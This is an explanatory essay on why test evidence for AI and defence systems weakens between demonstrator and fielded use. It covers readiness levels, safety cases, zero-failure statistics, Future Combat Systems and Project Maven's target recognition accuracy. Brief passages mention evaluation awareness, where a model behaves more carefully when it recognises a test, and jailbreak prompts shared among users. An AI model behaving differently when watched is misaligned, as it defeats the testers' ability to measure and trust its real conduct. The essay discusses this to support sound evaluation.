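# How safety evidence degrades as AI moves from prototype to fielded system

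## Readiness levels, safety evidence and the step from prototype to field

A developer tests a chatbot on a few thousand prompts, finds no dangerous answers and releases it. The public then sends it billions of prompts a day, and a few draw out dangerous answers that the test missed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) treats this mismatch of scale as a basic weakness of language model testing, since a typical evaluation set contains only hundreds to thousands of queries.

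Chatbots are one instance of a wider problem. Engineers usually gather the first evidence about an AI system from a demonstrator, an early version built to show that something can work and tested under conditions they choose. People eventually rely on the fielded system, the version in routine use, with real inputs, updates and the full volume of traffic. Safety evidence means the test results, analyses and operating records offered to support a claim that a system is acceptably safe. When the evidence comes from the demonstrator and the claim is about the fielded system, the strength of the claim depends on how much has changed between the two. Space and defence engineers met a version of this difficulty decades before machine learning became common, and they developed a vocabulary for it.

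### The nine technology readiness levels

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a position on a nine-step scale that runs from basic principles to a system with a record of successful operation. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sets out the levels in its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). The table condenses them, along with examples of the evidence that software needs at each level.

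| TRL | Definition | Typical evidence for software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Research articles, an early laboratory model |
| 2 | Concept or application formulated | Analytic studies, small units of code |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Algorithms running on a stand-in processor in a laboratory |
| 4 | Component validation in a laboratory | A standalone prototype working on representative data |
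| 5 | Component validation in a relevant environment | A system architecture with performance requirements, and control over software versions |
| 6 | Prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | Tests of a near-final prototype, and an analysis of how test and real conditions differ |
| 7 | Prototype demonstration in an operational environment | Measurements of critical properties against requirements in real conditions |
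| 8 | Actual system complete and qualified | Published documentation and tracking of software resources |
| 9 | Actual system proven in operation | Reports that confirm operational success |

The scale began at NASA, where planners in 1969 suggested a technology readiness review for a future space station, modelled on the checks that crews make before a flight, according to *From NASA to EU*, a history of the scale (Héder, 2017). A NASA researcher drew up seven levels in 1974, and formal definitions followed in 1989. John Mankins, also at NASA, added the top two levels, and his *Technology Readiness Levels* (1995) discussed all nine and gave examples of each. In 1999 GAO applied the scale to US weapons programmes, traced most of their extra cost and delay to immature technology, and recommended that the Department of Defense acquire nothing below level 7. The European Space Agency took up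 the scale in the mid-2000s, and the European Union brought it into its general research funding with Horizon 2020. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026) still define the same nine levels for research grants.

According to NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, a technology readiness level is, at its most basic, a description of performance history. The scale doesn't measure failure rates or harm, and GAO notes that a readiness assessment doesn't assign a level of risk to a project. A system can therefore reach level 9, the highest, and still injure people at an unacceptable rate. Researchers have since written versions of the scale for machine learning, and others have proposed separate scales for assurance.

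### Laboratory, relevant and operational environments

Each readiness level differs from the next largely in where the test takes place. In a laboratory, engineers control nearly everything. Mankins's example for level 4 is a new control algorithm for aircraft electronics, which engineers would run partly on a computer and partly on a workbench, with simulated inputs in place of a vehicle.

A relevant environment reproduces the key stresses of real use, which GAO calls the "most important and most stressing aspects" of operation. A new material for solar panels, for example, might be tested in a vacuum chamber with artificial sunlight. An operational environment is the setting in which the system will actually be used. Occasionally the two are the same. Mankins describes a radiator that sheds heat through liquid droplets. Its success depends on microgravity, vacuum and temperature acting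 together, so the only relevant environment for it is space.

Choosing a relevant environment thus requires judging which stresses matter. GAO advises assessors to derive it from the aspects of real operation that put the technology at risk. Engineers can list and reproduce risks such as heat, vibration and vacuum. For information technology the guide's list is longer and includes data formats, data rates, other applications running alongside, and the nature of the cyber adversary. For an AI system, the content of its inputs and the habits of its users also matter. If the test team does not know that a certain kind of input causes trouble, it will probably leave that input out of the test environment, and the system will pass without being tested on it.

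NASA's early practice took some account of how well a test could represent real conditions. According to Héder, the agency would accept electronic circuits for a mission at level 5, after ground tests in a simulated environment, but wanted propulsion systems at level 6 and preferably level 7. Later users of the scale mostly dropped this distinction between kinds of technology.

### Assurance cases and the degradation of evidence

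A test result supports a safety claim only through an argument, and several industries require developers to write that argument down. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses the common name "safety case" and divides it into four parts. The objectives state what "safe enough" means, the arguments explain why the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise.

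Safety cases spread from energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to doubt that complying with design rules was enough. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence for this. Critics worry about false assurance, since an adequate safety case is very hard to write and hard to review.

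The scope of a safety case needs particular attention when the system keeps changing. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a highly capable general-purpose model that anyone with a free online account can use. It leaves a margin for further training and for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools. Once the system exceeds that margin, the developer must prepare a new case.

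Safety evidence degrades when a change in the system or its use weakens the support that past evidence gives a safety claim. The test result itself remains true. If a model misread none of 500 scans at one hospital in March, that result supports a claim about April's patients at the same hospital more strongly than a claim about next year's patients at another. Degradation does not imply that the system has become more dangerous. An update may well make it safer, but tests of the earlier version cannot show this.

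If engineers put a flight-proven system into a new architecture and environment, NASA initially lowers it to TRL 5. Further analysis may raise it to 6 or 7 if the new setting closely resembles the old, but the system is "no longer at TRL 9". Mankins applied the same reasoning to upgrades, so a new engine for an existing launch vehicle does not inherit the vehicle's level and has to start lower on the scale.

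Evidence can also degrade when the system itself doesn't change. Héder's example is SHA-1, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a message to help the recipient detect tampering. When SHA-1 was new, even well-funded states could not produce two messages with the same fingerprint. By 2015, better machines had reduced the price of doing so on rented cloud computers to around $100,000. Héder concludes that a readiness level for information technology means almost nothing without a named environment and a date. He contrasts this with space, where the environment hardly changes and proof of performance stays useful for longer. Most AI systems are much more like SHA-1 than a satellite in this respect.

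### Six changes between demonstrator and fielded system

Six things can change on the way from a demonstrator to a fielded system.

1. The system itself. Developers retrain the model, replace a sensor or add new components around it. GAO names poor communication of changes as the most common pitfall in readiness assessments, particularly where separate organisations develop the technology and the larger system in parallel.
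2. Its inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers built or tested a model and the data it meets in use. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test can narrow the gap, though not for shifts that come with time.
3. Its users and their workflow. Trained testers give way to busy staff or to the public, who may ignore an output, trust it too much or consult it at a different point in their work. The software evidence that GAO lists brings in this human side late: at level 6, analysis of the user environment need only have begun.
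4. The volume of use. A failure that is too rare to appear in a test can become a daily event.
5. The outcome being measured. Testers may score whether a model's label matches an expert's, while a hospital needs to know whether patients do better.
6. Whether the system can tell that it is under test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and this recognition may change how the model behaves.

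These overlap in practice. A new group of users brings new inputs, and growth in volume usually brings both new users and new inputs. Distinguishing them is still useful because they call for different remedies. For instance, fresh data from a second hospital would help with a change of inputs, but not with nurses who have stopped reading the alerts.

### What a clean test record can show

Developers often cite tests without failures as evidence, and statisticians have a simple rule for how strong that evidence is. With no failures in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* trials succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The bound is the *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events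 that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death to use the rule when *n* is above 30.

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. That record is compatible with 1,000 failures a day at a million daily uses, and with a million failures a day at a billion. To be equally confident that a system with a million daily uses fails less than once a day on average, a developer would need about three million consecutive trials without a failure.

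The bound is an upper limit on the rate and can be a poor estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, whereas the old agent caused one in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so the data from these patients alone cannot show that the new agent is as safe. But doctors would hardly expect a risk that high before seeing the data. If they start from the old agent's rate and allow a 5% chance that the new agent is more than five times as risky, the same 167 patients imply an expected risk of 0.022% and a 95% upper limit of 0.11%.

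Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use everything they know and report the full range of uncertainty rather than fall back on a worst case. This is a fair objection to quoting 3/*n* as a prediction. However, the lower figures depend on experience with the old agent, and they hold only as far as the new agent resembles it. An AI developer who has replaced most of a model therefore has less justification for relying on its predecessor's record.

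The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they come from the conditions of use. A higher volume of use is the only one of the six changes that violates neither assumption. The bound on the failure rate per use still holds, and only the total number of failures grows.

Jones and colleagues' method partly avoids the need for millions of trials. They estimate an elicitation probability for each query, which is the probability that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 99 times in 100 will probably produce a refusal in a single trial, yet its elicitation probability is 1%. If the queries have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), which rises with *n* even when every probability is small. The researchers convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*). Near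 the top of the range, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to a larger deployment.

When the method used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, it came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Its forecasts for the single most dangerous query were too low in 34% of cases, and underestimates are the worse error here because they reassure the developer. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it accounts for the change in volume but not for the other five changes.

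New inputs break the assumption about conditions of use, since 3,000 clean trials on one hospital's scans limit the estimated failure rate only for that hospital's scans. A change to the system also breaks it, because the trials tested a version that is no longer in service. So does a change of users, if the failure rate depends on what people do with the output. A change in the outcome of concern is easier to miss. The trials produced no failures of the kind the testers counted, but they set no limit on other kinds.

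Independence fails mainly because a demonstrator tends to get its inputs and users from few sources. If the 3,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios run 30 times each, and a given scenario always turns out the same way, the record amounts to 100 independent trials and the bound rises from 0.1% to 3%. Using a small team of testers has a similar but milder effect, because the team's habits shape every trial. Failures in the field can also be linked. A user who finds a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards can pass it on to thousands of others, and a faulty update reaches every copy of a system at about the same time. Failures may then arrive in clusters, and a daily average will understate the worst day.

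Evaluation awareness also breaks the assumption about conditions of use, and a larger sample does not fix this. If a model behaves more carefully whenever it recognises a test, even three million clean trials measure only its careful behaviour. Testers would need trials that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or records of real use.

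## Readiness assessment in US weapons programmes

In US defence acquisition, readiness levels matter most at Milestone B, the decision that officially starts a major weapons programme. At this point the Department of Defense (DOD) commits large sums to engineering and manufacturing development. By law, a senior official must first certify, based on an independent review, that the programme's technology has worked in a relevant environment, which corresponds to level 6. DOD also requires a technology readiness assessment before the decision, and GAO's 2020 guide breaks such an assessment into five steps.

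### How an assessment works

The programme manager first drafts a plan that states the assessment's purpose and budget, and how the assessors will handle dissent. A team of experts, usually from outside the programme office, then reviews the plan. GAO recommends that the experts sign statements of independence.

The second step is to choose the critical technologies. A technology is critical if it is new or put to a new use, and the system needs it to meet its performance requirements within budget and on schedule. The team goes through the whole system part by part and records why it selected some technologies and left out others. These choices matter because only the selected technologies are assigned a readiness level.

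In the third step, the team agrees with the programme manager on what evidence would justify each level. It then examines test reports and drawings and interviews the officials who ran the tests. The team can decline to give a rating if the tested article differed too much from the real system, or the test environment from the real operating environment. Large programmes may sort their technologies into groups, and each group then takes the level of its least mature technology.

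The fourth step is to write the report. Managers check its facts and respond in writing. If they disagree with the team about a technology's readiness level, the report presents both views with the evidence for each. Finally, officials act on the findings. If a technology is immature, they can switch to an older alternative, pay for further development under a formal plan, or revise the programme's cost and schedule.

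A readiness rating describes a technology only at the time of the assessment. There is no standard for how long a rating stays valid, but the experts GAO consulted estimated one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. Major programmes now take just over 12 years on average from their start to the first delivery of a usable capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). On those figures, a rating given at Milestone B is out of date long before anyone uses the weapon.

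GAO also concedes that the method fits some software badly. Assessors can judge software embedded in a machine by watching the machine, but standalone software has no physical properties to observe. AI models that run on ordinary computers, such as the image-recognition software that armed forces now test, are standalone software. Planners also tend to overlook reused code, which may be effectively new once it runs in a different application.

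### GAO's 1999 comparison

The case for spending this effort rests heavily on GAO's *Best Practices* (1999), the study that led to the recommendation of level 7. GAO examined 23 technologies from six commercial firms with a reputation for developing advanced products quickly and from five DOD weapons programmes, some of which had run into trouble. GAO asked the managers of each technology what readiness level it had reached when it entered product development, and compared the answers with how the products turned out.

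The readiness levels ranged from 2 to 9. Programmes that launched with key technologies at levels 6 to 8 had met their cost, schedule and performance targets or were on course to meet them. DOD programmes that accepted technologies at level 5 or below had large cost increases and delays. The table lists the four products for which GAO published figures side by side.

| Product | Levels of key technologies at launch | Cost growth | Schedule delay |
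|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour submunition | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8, 8 | None | None |

GAO's explanation was mostly organisational. In the successful cases, research groups kept a technology until it was mature and treated failed tests as normal. Product managers could wait or change their requirements. Hughes delayed its satellite for more than ten years until the solar cells were ready, and when a new weapon ejection system for the Virginia class submarine failed to mature, the Navy settled for an existing one. The Comanche's managers lacked this freedom because the Army required advanced sensors and electronics.

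DOD did not usually fund its research organisations to take a technology past readiness level 5, while weapons programmes could attract much larger budgets. Developers therefore often had to move an immature technology into a weapons programme to get the money to finish it.

This account is plausible, but the comparison behind it is weak statistical evidence. GAO chose the commercial firms because they were successful, and managers assigned the readiness levels when they already knew which projects had gone wrong. Commercial firms also launch products later in development than DOD does, so high readiness and commercial management went together, and the study cannot fully separate their effects. GAO noted that the Comanche's budget, scope and pace had changed repeatedly for other reasons.

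The effective sample is also smaller than 23, because the five technologies in the Comanche share a single cost overrun. Comparing only the five DOD programmes would remove the difference between commercial and military management, but would leave a very small sample. If two programmes went well and three badly, chance alone would produce a perfect split by readiness one time in ten.

### Future Combat Systems

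The Army went ahead with its Future Combat Systems (FCS) programme despite knowing that its readiness levels were low. The original plan called for 18 types of manned and robotic vehicles, aircraft, sensors and munitions, joined by a wireless network. The vehicles would be lighter than existing tanks, and their crews would rely less on armour and more on information that let them find the enemy and fire first.

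The Army's Future Combat Systems (FCS) programme passed Milestone B in May 2003. Edward Aldridge, then the under-secretary of defense for acquisition, signed the decision, which opened a development phase worth nearly $15 billion (Nextgov, *Future Combat pushed to next decade*, 2003). That August, GAO's *FCS Program Issues* concluded that the phase had begun with more risk than either best practice or DOD guidance recommended, because many critical technologies were "significantly immature". The Army was already using readiness levels to track these technologies.

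Army leaders went ahead because they believed that working on all the elements at once offered the best chance of making them work well together, according to Nextgov's *Army, GAO clash on FCS* (2004). They also wanted to start equipping units in 2010. Officials doubted that the Army could meet the chief of staff's aggressive timetable through its usual acquisition process, so they hired Boeing to manage much of the work. The argument for joint development has some force, because the requirements of a network and of the vehicles that rely on it affect each other. But the Army could have tested the combination without committing to a full programme. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, its 2004 testimony to Congress, suggested maturing the most critical technologies first and then bundling them in demonstrations.

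The table shows the Army's own ratings, as compiled in GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009).

| Date | Level 7 or above | Level 6 | Level 5 or below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme start, 2003 | 0 | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| August 2006 | 1 | 34 | 11 | 46 |
| July 2007 | 2 | 30 | 12 | 44 |
| January 2009 | 3 | 37 | 4 | 44 |

The number of technologies counted as mature depends on the threshold. In July 2007, 2 of the 44 critical technologies (5%) had reached level 7, the standard recommended by GAO and preferred under DOD policy, while 32 (73%) had reached level 6, the minimum DOD would accept. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, published in March 2008, gives both figures and reports that the programme had by then run for almost five years and spent $12 billion. When the programme began, only 10 of the 52 technologies on the original list met even the lower standard. Percentages from different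 years are not strictly comparable, because the Army removed technologies from the list along the way, including some that were close to maturity.

The Army's forecasts were poor too. In 2003 it expected every critical technology to reach level 6 by 2006. In September 2006 it expected 80% to do so by 2007, but 73% did. Eight technologies were only as mature in 2007 as at the start, or less mature. One was the set of algorithms meant to keep the network's service reliable, on which the idea of trading armour for information depended.

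Congress ordered a review for 2009 to decide whether to continue, restructure or end the Future Combat Systems (FCS) programme, and told DOD to determine whether each critical technology had reached at least technology readiness level 6. By then the estimated cost was $159 billion. *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (Pernin, Axelband and colleagues, 2012) records that DOD cancelled FCS in 2009 and that some of its efforts passed to follow-on programmes. GAO's guide dates the cancellation to 2011 and attributes it to a combination of technical problems, the acquisition strategy, cost and weak oversight, so FCS does not show the effect of technology readiness alone.

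### Optimistic ratings and ratings from another use

FCS also shows that the ratings themselves can be unreliable. GAO observes that program managers have an incentive to accept immature technology because its promised performance helps to win funding, and that contractors may be too optimistic before a contract is awarded.

The Army rated a new family of military radios at readiness level 6, but the office developing the radios told GAO that three of their component technologies were not mature enough for that rating. In 2008 independent reviewers questioned the Army's level 6 ratings for three networking technologies, including one of these radios. GAO found that 13 of the 37 technologies at level 6 in January 2009 were still waiting for independent reviewers to confirm the rating. Excluding those 13 reduces the number of technologies that met DOD's minimum from 40 of 44 to 27. In another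 case, reviewers marked down a munition's guidance system in 2007 but accepted level 6 after the Army supplied more information.

Some ratings were based on a different design or vehicle from the one the Army planned to use. The Army had rated its active protection system, which shoots down incoming rounds, at level 6 based on a concept it later rejected. The design it chose was only at level 5. Even the two technologies at level 7 in July 2007 had been rated on their use outside FCS. One was a system for monitoring soldiers' health and treating casualties, which the Army was fielding with its existing Stryker brigades. The other was Excalibur, a guided artillery shell already in use with older howitzers. The Army had not yet built the FCS vehicles, and it warned in its own reports that the shell might not be fully compatible with the planned FCS cannon. Under NASA's rule for putting proven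 equipment into a new architecture and environment, both technologies would initially have gone back to level 5.

People who use the scale elsewhere report similar difficulties. Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues (2020), in *Technology readiness levels: Shortcomings and improvement opportunities*, interviewed 19 employees of seven organisations and identified 15 challenges, which they sorted into system complexity, planning and review, and the validity of the assessment. They then surveyed practitioners with a best-worst choice experiment, in which people pick the most and least important items from a set and so cannot call everything important. Respondents judged problems of system complexity the most critical, even though researchers had already proposed ways to deal with them. The survey measures practitioners' concerns and can't show how often ratings are wrong, but FCS suggests that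 their concern about complexity is justified.

### Integration and the System Readiness Level

Army engineers stopped tracking an FCS technology once it reached level 6 because they considered everything beyond that to be integration. GAO disagreed, because fitting a technology into the space, weight and power available on a real vehicle is a large part of what level 7 means, and it often forces designers to make trade-offs.

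Integration also creates risks that no single component has. GAO reported that the Army had tested the FCS network with 30 nodes, whereas a brigade might need as many as 5,000, and this kind of mobile network performs worse as nodes are added. The Army based its confidence that FCS would match or outperform existing forces on simulations. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises DOD, warned that these simulations almost certainly missed important aspects of live behaviour.

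Small shortfalls can also add up. FCS crews were to have three layers of protection: seeing the enemy first, shooting down incoming rounds, and armour. GAO asked what would happen if each layer fell 10% short. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer independently deals with 80% of threats. Then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, get through all three. If each layer deals with only 72%, the figure is 0.28 × 0.28 × 0.28, or 2.2%, nearly three times as many. A fault that weakened several layers at once, such as a network failure, would let even more through. Separate readiness levels for the sensors, the interceptor and the armour do not measure these combined effects.

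In 2006 researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed a System Readiness Level (SRL) to fill the gap. Their method gives each connection between two technologies an integration readiness level (IRL), and combines these with the ordinary technology levels. In the standard version, the assessor first divides every level by 9, so that the top of each scale is 1. The score for technology *i* is then

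SRL*ᵢ* = (1/*nᵢ*) × Σ*ⱼ* (IRL*ᵢⱼ* × TRL*ⱼ*)

The sum covers technology *i* and every technology connected to it, *nᵢ* technologies in total. Technology *i* counts as perfectly integrated with itself (IRL = 1). The system's score is the average of its technologies' scores.

A camera at level 9 might be connected to recognition software at level 6, with the connection itself at level 3. Dividing each level by 9 gives 1, 0.67 and 0.33. The camera then scores (1 × 1 + 0.33 × 0.67)/2 = 0.61, and the software scores (1 × 0.67 + 0.33 × 1)/2 = 0.50. The system scores 0.56, the average of the two.

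The objection is that readiness levels are ordinal numbers, which rank technologies without measuring the distance between them. Level 6 is higher than level 3, but multiplying the levels treats it as twice as ready, and nothing in the definitions supports that. GAO similarly calls the numbers on the manufacturing readiness scale "simply a convenient naming convention". If only the order matters, an assessor could just as well replace the levels 1 to 9 with their squares or square roots, rescaled so that the highest is 1. The table does this for three imaginary systems with two technologies each.

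| Technology levels | Integration level | SRL score | Score using squares | Score using square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 6 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 9 and 3 | 6 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

The ordinary formula gives all three systems the same score. Using squares instead ranks the system with two level 6 technologies last, and using square roots ranks it first, although the evidence about it has not changed. The score also doesn't show which part of a system is weakest. The first system has fairly mature technologies but a poor connection, and the second has software that is only a laboratory proof of concept, so they need quite different work.

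Such an index may still be useful for tracking one system over time, as long as nobody treats small differences as meaningful. GAO reports that several programmes have used the wider method successfully, though it has a much shorter history than ordinary readiness assessment. A simpler option, which requires no arithmetic, is to report the lowest technology level and the lowest integration level side by side. For the three systems above, that gives 6 and 3, 3 and 6, and 6 and 6.

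### Do readiness levels predict how a programme turns out?

A convincing statistical test would use ratings that independent assessors gave before anyone knew the outcome. It would cover many programmes, including cancelled ones, and allow for differences in size and difficulty. GAO's 1999 study falls well short of this, and FCS is a single case.

DOD uses a route called the middle tier of acquisition to build prototypes or field equipment within five years. GAO's 2026 assessment found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, in some cases at level 3 or 4. GAO counted level 7 as mature, or level 6 for satellites, which are hard to test in space. Of eight programmes still on the route, seven still had immature technologies. Two hypersonic missile programmes with immature technologies had delayed their move to the next stage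 by at least a year. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years.

The pattern agrees with the 1999 study, and here GAO could compare a programme's technologies at the start with their later progress. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readiness. The F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in the 1970s, so its task was easier in many ways besides the maturity of its critical technologies. A hypersonic missile would probably take longer than an updated fighter even if both began at the same level.

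Some programmes also lack ratings. Since 2018, 11 programmes on this route have started without identifying any critical technologies, so those outside GAO's group of 18 did not necessarily begin with mature ones. The Army's XM30 infantry fighting vehicle programme identified its critical technologies only seven years after joining the route, and several proved to be immature. Excluding such programmes for lack of data would leave out some of those most likely to run into trouble.

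On balance, the evidence supports treating a low readiness level as a warning of delay and extra cost, but not using it to make numerical forecasts, such as a given percentage of cost growth for each missing level.

The evidence on safety is much thinner, because these studies measure cost, time and whether a weapon meets its requirements. None of them compares readiness levels with injuries or dangerous failures in service. Cancelled programmes make that comparison harder, because it could include only systems that completed development. FCS, for example, never reached the field as planned, so it has no operating record to compare with its ratings.

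Low readiness could still affect safety indirectly by using up the time set aside for testing. In the 2026 assessment, eight major programmes had delayed events such as operational testing or production reviews without officially delaying the date the weapon was due to be usable. If those dates hold, engineers will have less time to find and fix faults before soldiers receive the equipment.

DOD is revising its rules. Its Acquisition Transformation Strategy of November 2025 would make readiness assessments part of every programme's risk management, and suggests that assessments of rapid prototypes could cover only integration. Assessing integration would address the gap that FCS exposed, but an assessment limited to it could miss a component that doesn't work by itself. In July 2026 GAO recommended that programmes meant for rapid delivery either start with mature technologies or develop immature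 ones separately, and DOD agreed. GAO made much the same argument in 1999, and DOD generally agreed then too.

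## Military target recognition and Project Maven

Some of the Army's readiness ratings for FCS came from a different design or vehicle, but outsiders could at least see that the hardware had changed. The same kind of mismatch can occur when object-recognition software receives images from a new sensor, and its users may see no sign of it.

### The Air Force's target recognition experiment

In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of experimental target recognition software. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the software did well under perfect conditions, when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor with a view from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right "maybe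 about 25 percent of the time" but reported 90% confidence in its answers, and he blamed the training data.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and measuring it requires knowing the correct answers. Confidence is a score the software computes for each answer. The scores are well calibrated if answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. An officer who trusted this software's scores would have expected about 10 wrong answers in every 100, but about 75 would have been wrong.

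Image classifiers often assign high confidence to wrong answers. A typical classifier scores an image against each category it was trained on, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. It does the same for an unfamiliar image, and one category may still get most of the total. Developers can adjust the scores to match the error rate on test images, but the adjustment is reliable only for images similar to those. A rule that hides every detection below 80% confidence would therefore have given little protection in Simpson's example.

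Simpson didn't give the number of images, the type of model, its accuracy with the first sensor or how the testers counted a right answer. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result can't show which of them caused the poor performance. The 90% is also ambiguous, since it could be an average score or the share of answers that the software rated as certain. Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was talking about an experiment.

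Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that this kind of brittleness comes from having too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. The obvious remedy is to train on images from more angles and sensors, but the Air Force has far fewer chances to photograph Chinese or Russian missiles than makers of driverless cars have to film pedestrians. Developers therefore increasingly use artificial images, which raise the same question of how closely they match real ones.

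### Project Maven, from drone video to targeting

Simpson didn't say that the software in his example belonged to Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts Maven's much longer history of use, drawing on a book by Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. The project grew out of a $120,000 demonstration in which a startup trained a model on unclassified drone video to put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the project in April 2017 and wanted AI in the field by the end of that year.

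The team met his deadline in Somalia, where special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. With help from a contractor, they later found that it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles. During one raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong. By the end of 2018, over 60 sites were using Maven.

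Google, an early contractor, decided not to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir, a data analytics company, built the platform that became the Maven Smart System, which puts detections and other intelligence on a shared digital map. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began trying it for targeting in 2020 and used it to help Ukraine two years later. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the algorithms weren't adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, so the Americans gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the models overnight, partly on images of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv. Kraus reports that the corps eventually passed as many as 267 possible targets to Ukraine in a day.

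Maven then spread quickly. A May 2024 contract with Palantir initially covered five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a particular function. By September 2026, every combatant command was using the system and the Pentagon was extending it to logistics and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

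Maven's software also changed. In late 2024 the Pentagon added Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which helps users rank targets and draft plans. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon later barred Anthropic from military work, after the company refused to support autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and turned to OpenAI and others. Any tests of Maven with Claude are weak evidence about how Maven performs with another model. Manson told Burnett and Kelly (2026) that she had heard claims that language models' errors can be controlled fairly well, and that this requires continual testing.

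### How accurate is Maven?

According to the most widely quoted figures, from 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times traces these figures to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg.

No newer figures for Maven's recognition accuracy appear to be public. The Pentagon has had time to retrain the models since 2024, so they may well be better now. More recent figures measure speed, and GZERO Media (2026) reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. Manson explains that the language models speed up the steps after image recognition but don't find targets in images. The 2024 figures therefore describe the image recognition component of the Maven Smart System, whose users also depend on its databases,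 its language models and the people who check the results.

The figures also don't show how well software and analysts perform together, which depends on how they divide the work. Suppose the software alone would find 60% of real tanks, analysts alone would find 84%, and their mistakes are independent. If analysts look only at what the software has flagged, the team finds 0.60 × 0.84, or about 50% of the tanks, which is fewer than analysts would find alone. If both search every image and the team keeps anything that either one finds, it misses only 0.40 × 0.16, or about 6%, though it also collects more false alarms. The software could therefore raise or lower the share of tanks found, depending on whether busy analysts still search the parts of each image it hasn't flagged.

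The share of detections that are false alarms also depends on how rare the targets are. If satellite images show 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are tanks, software that finds 60 of the tanks and mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for tanks will produce 60 correct detections and 99 wrong ones. In an area with few military vehicles, most of its detections would be wrong even if its accuracy looked respectable in a test with equal numbers of tanks and trucks.

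Automatic target recognition has proved even harder on small drones. The Maven team adapted its algorithms to run on drones and trained them on images of Chinese vessels. The algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson reports that target recognition on drones has not succeeded so far, partly because each type of drone needs its own integration work. A Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

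### Independent testing and the 2026 order

Soldiers and developers have tried Maven in many settings, including live-fire exercises. Independent operational testing is more demanding because the people who judge the results do not answer to the programme. The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983, oversees this testing.

No independent operational test of Maven from before it was widely used appears to be public. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no entry for Maven among its department-wide or Army programmes. This is weak evidence that no such test took place, since a classified evaluation may exist: Maven's budget is classified, and the project has for years been exempt from freedom of information requests. But outsiders cannot check how Maven performed when ordinary users operated it before it reached most of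 the armed forces.

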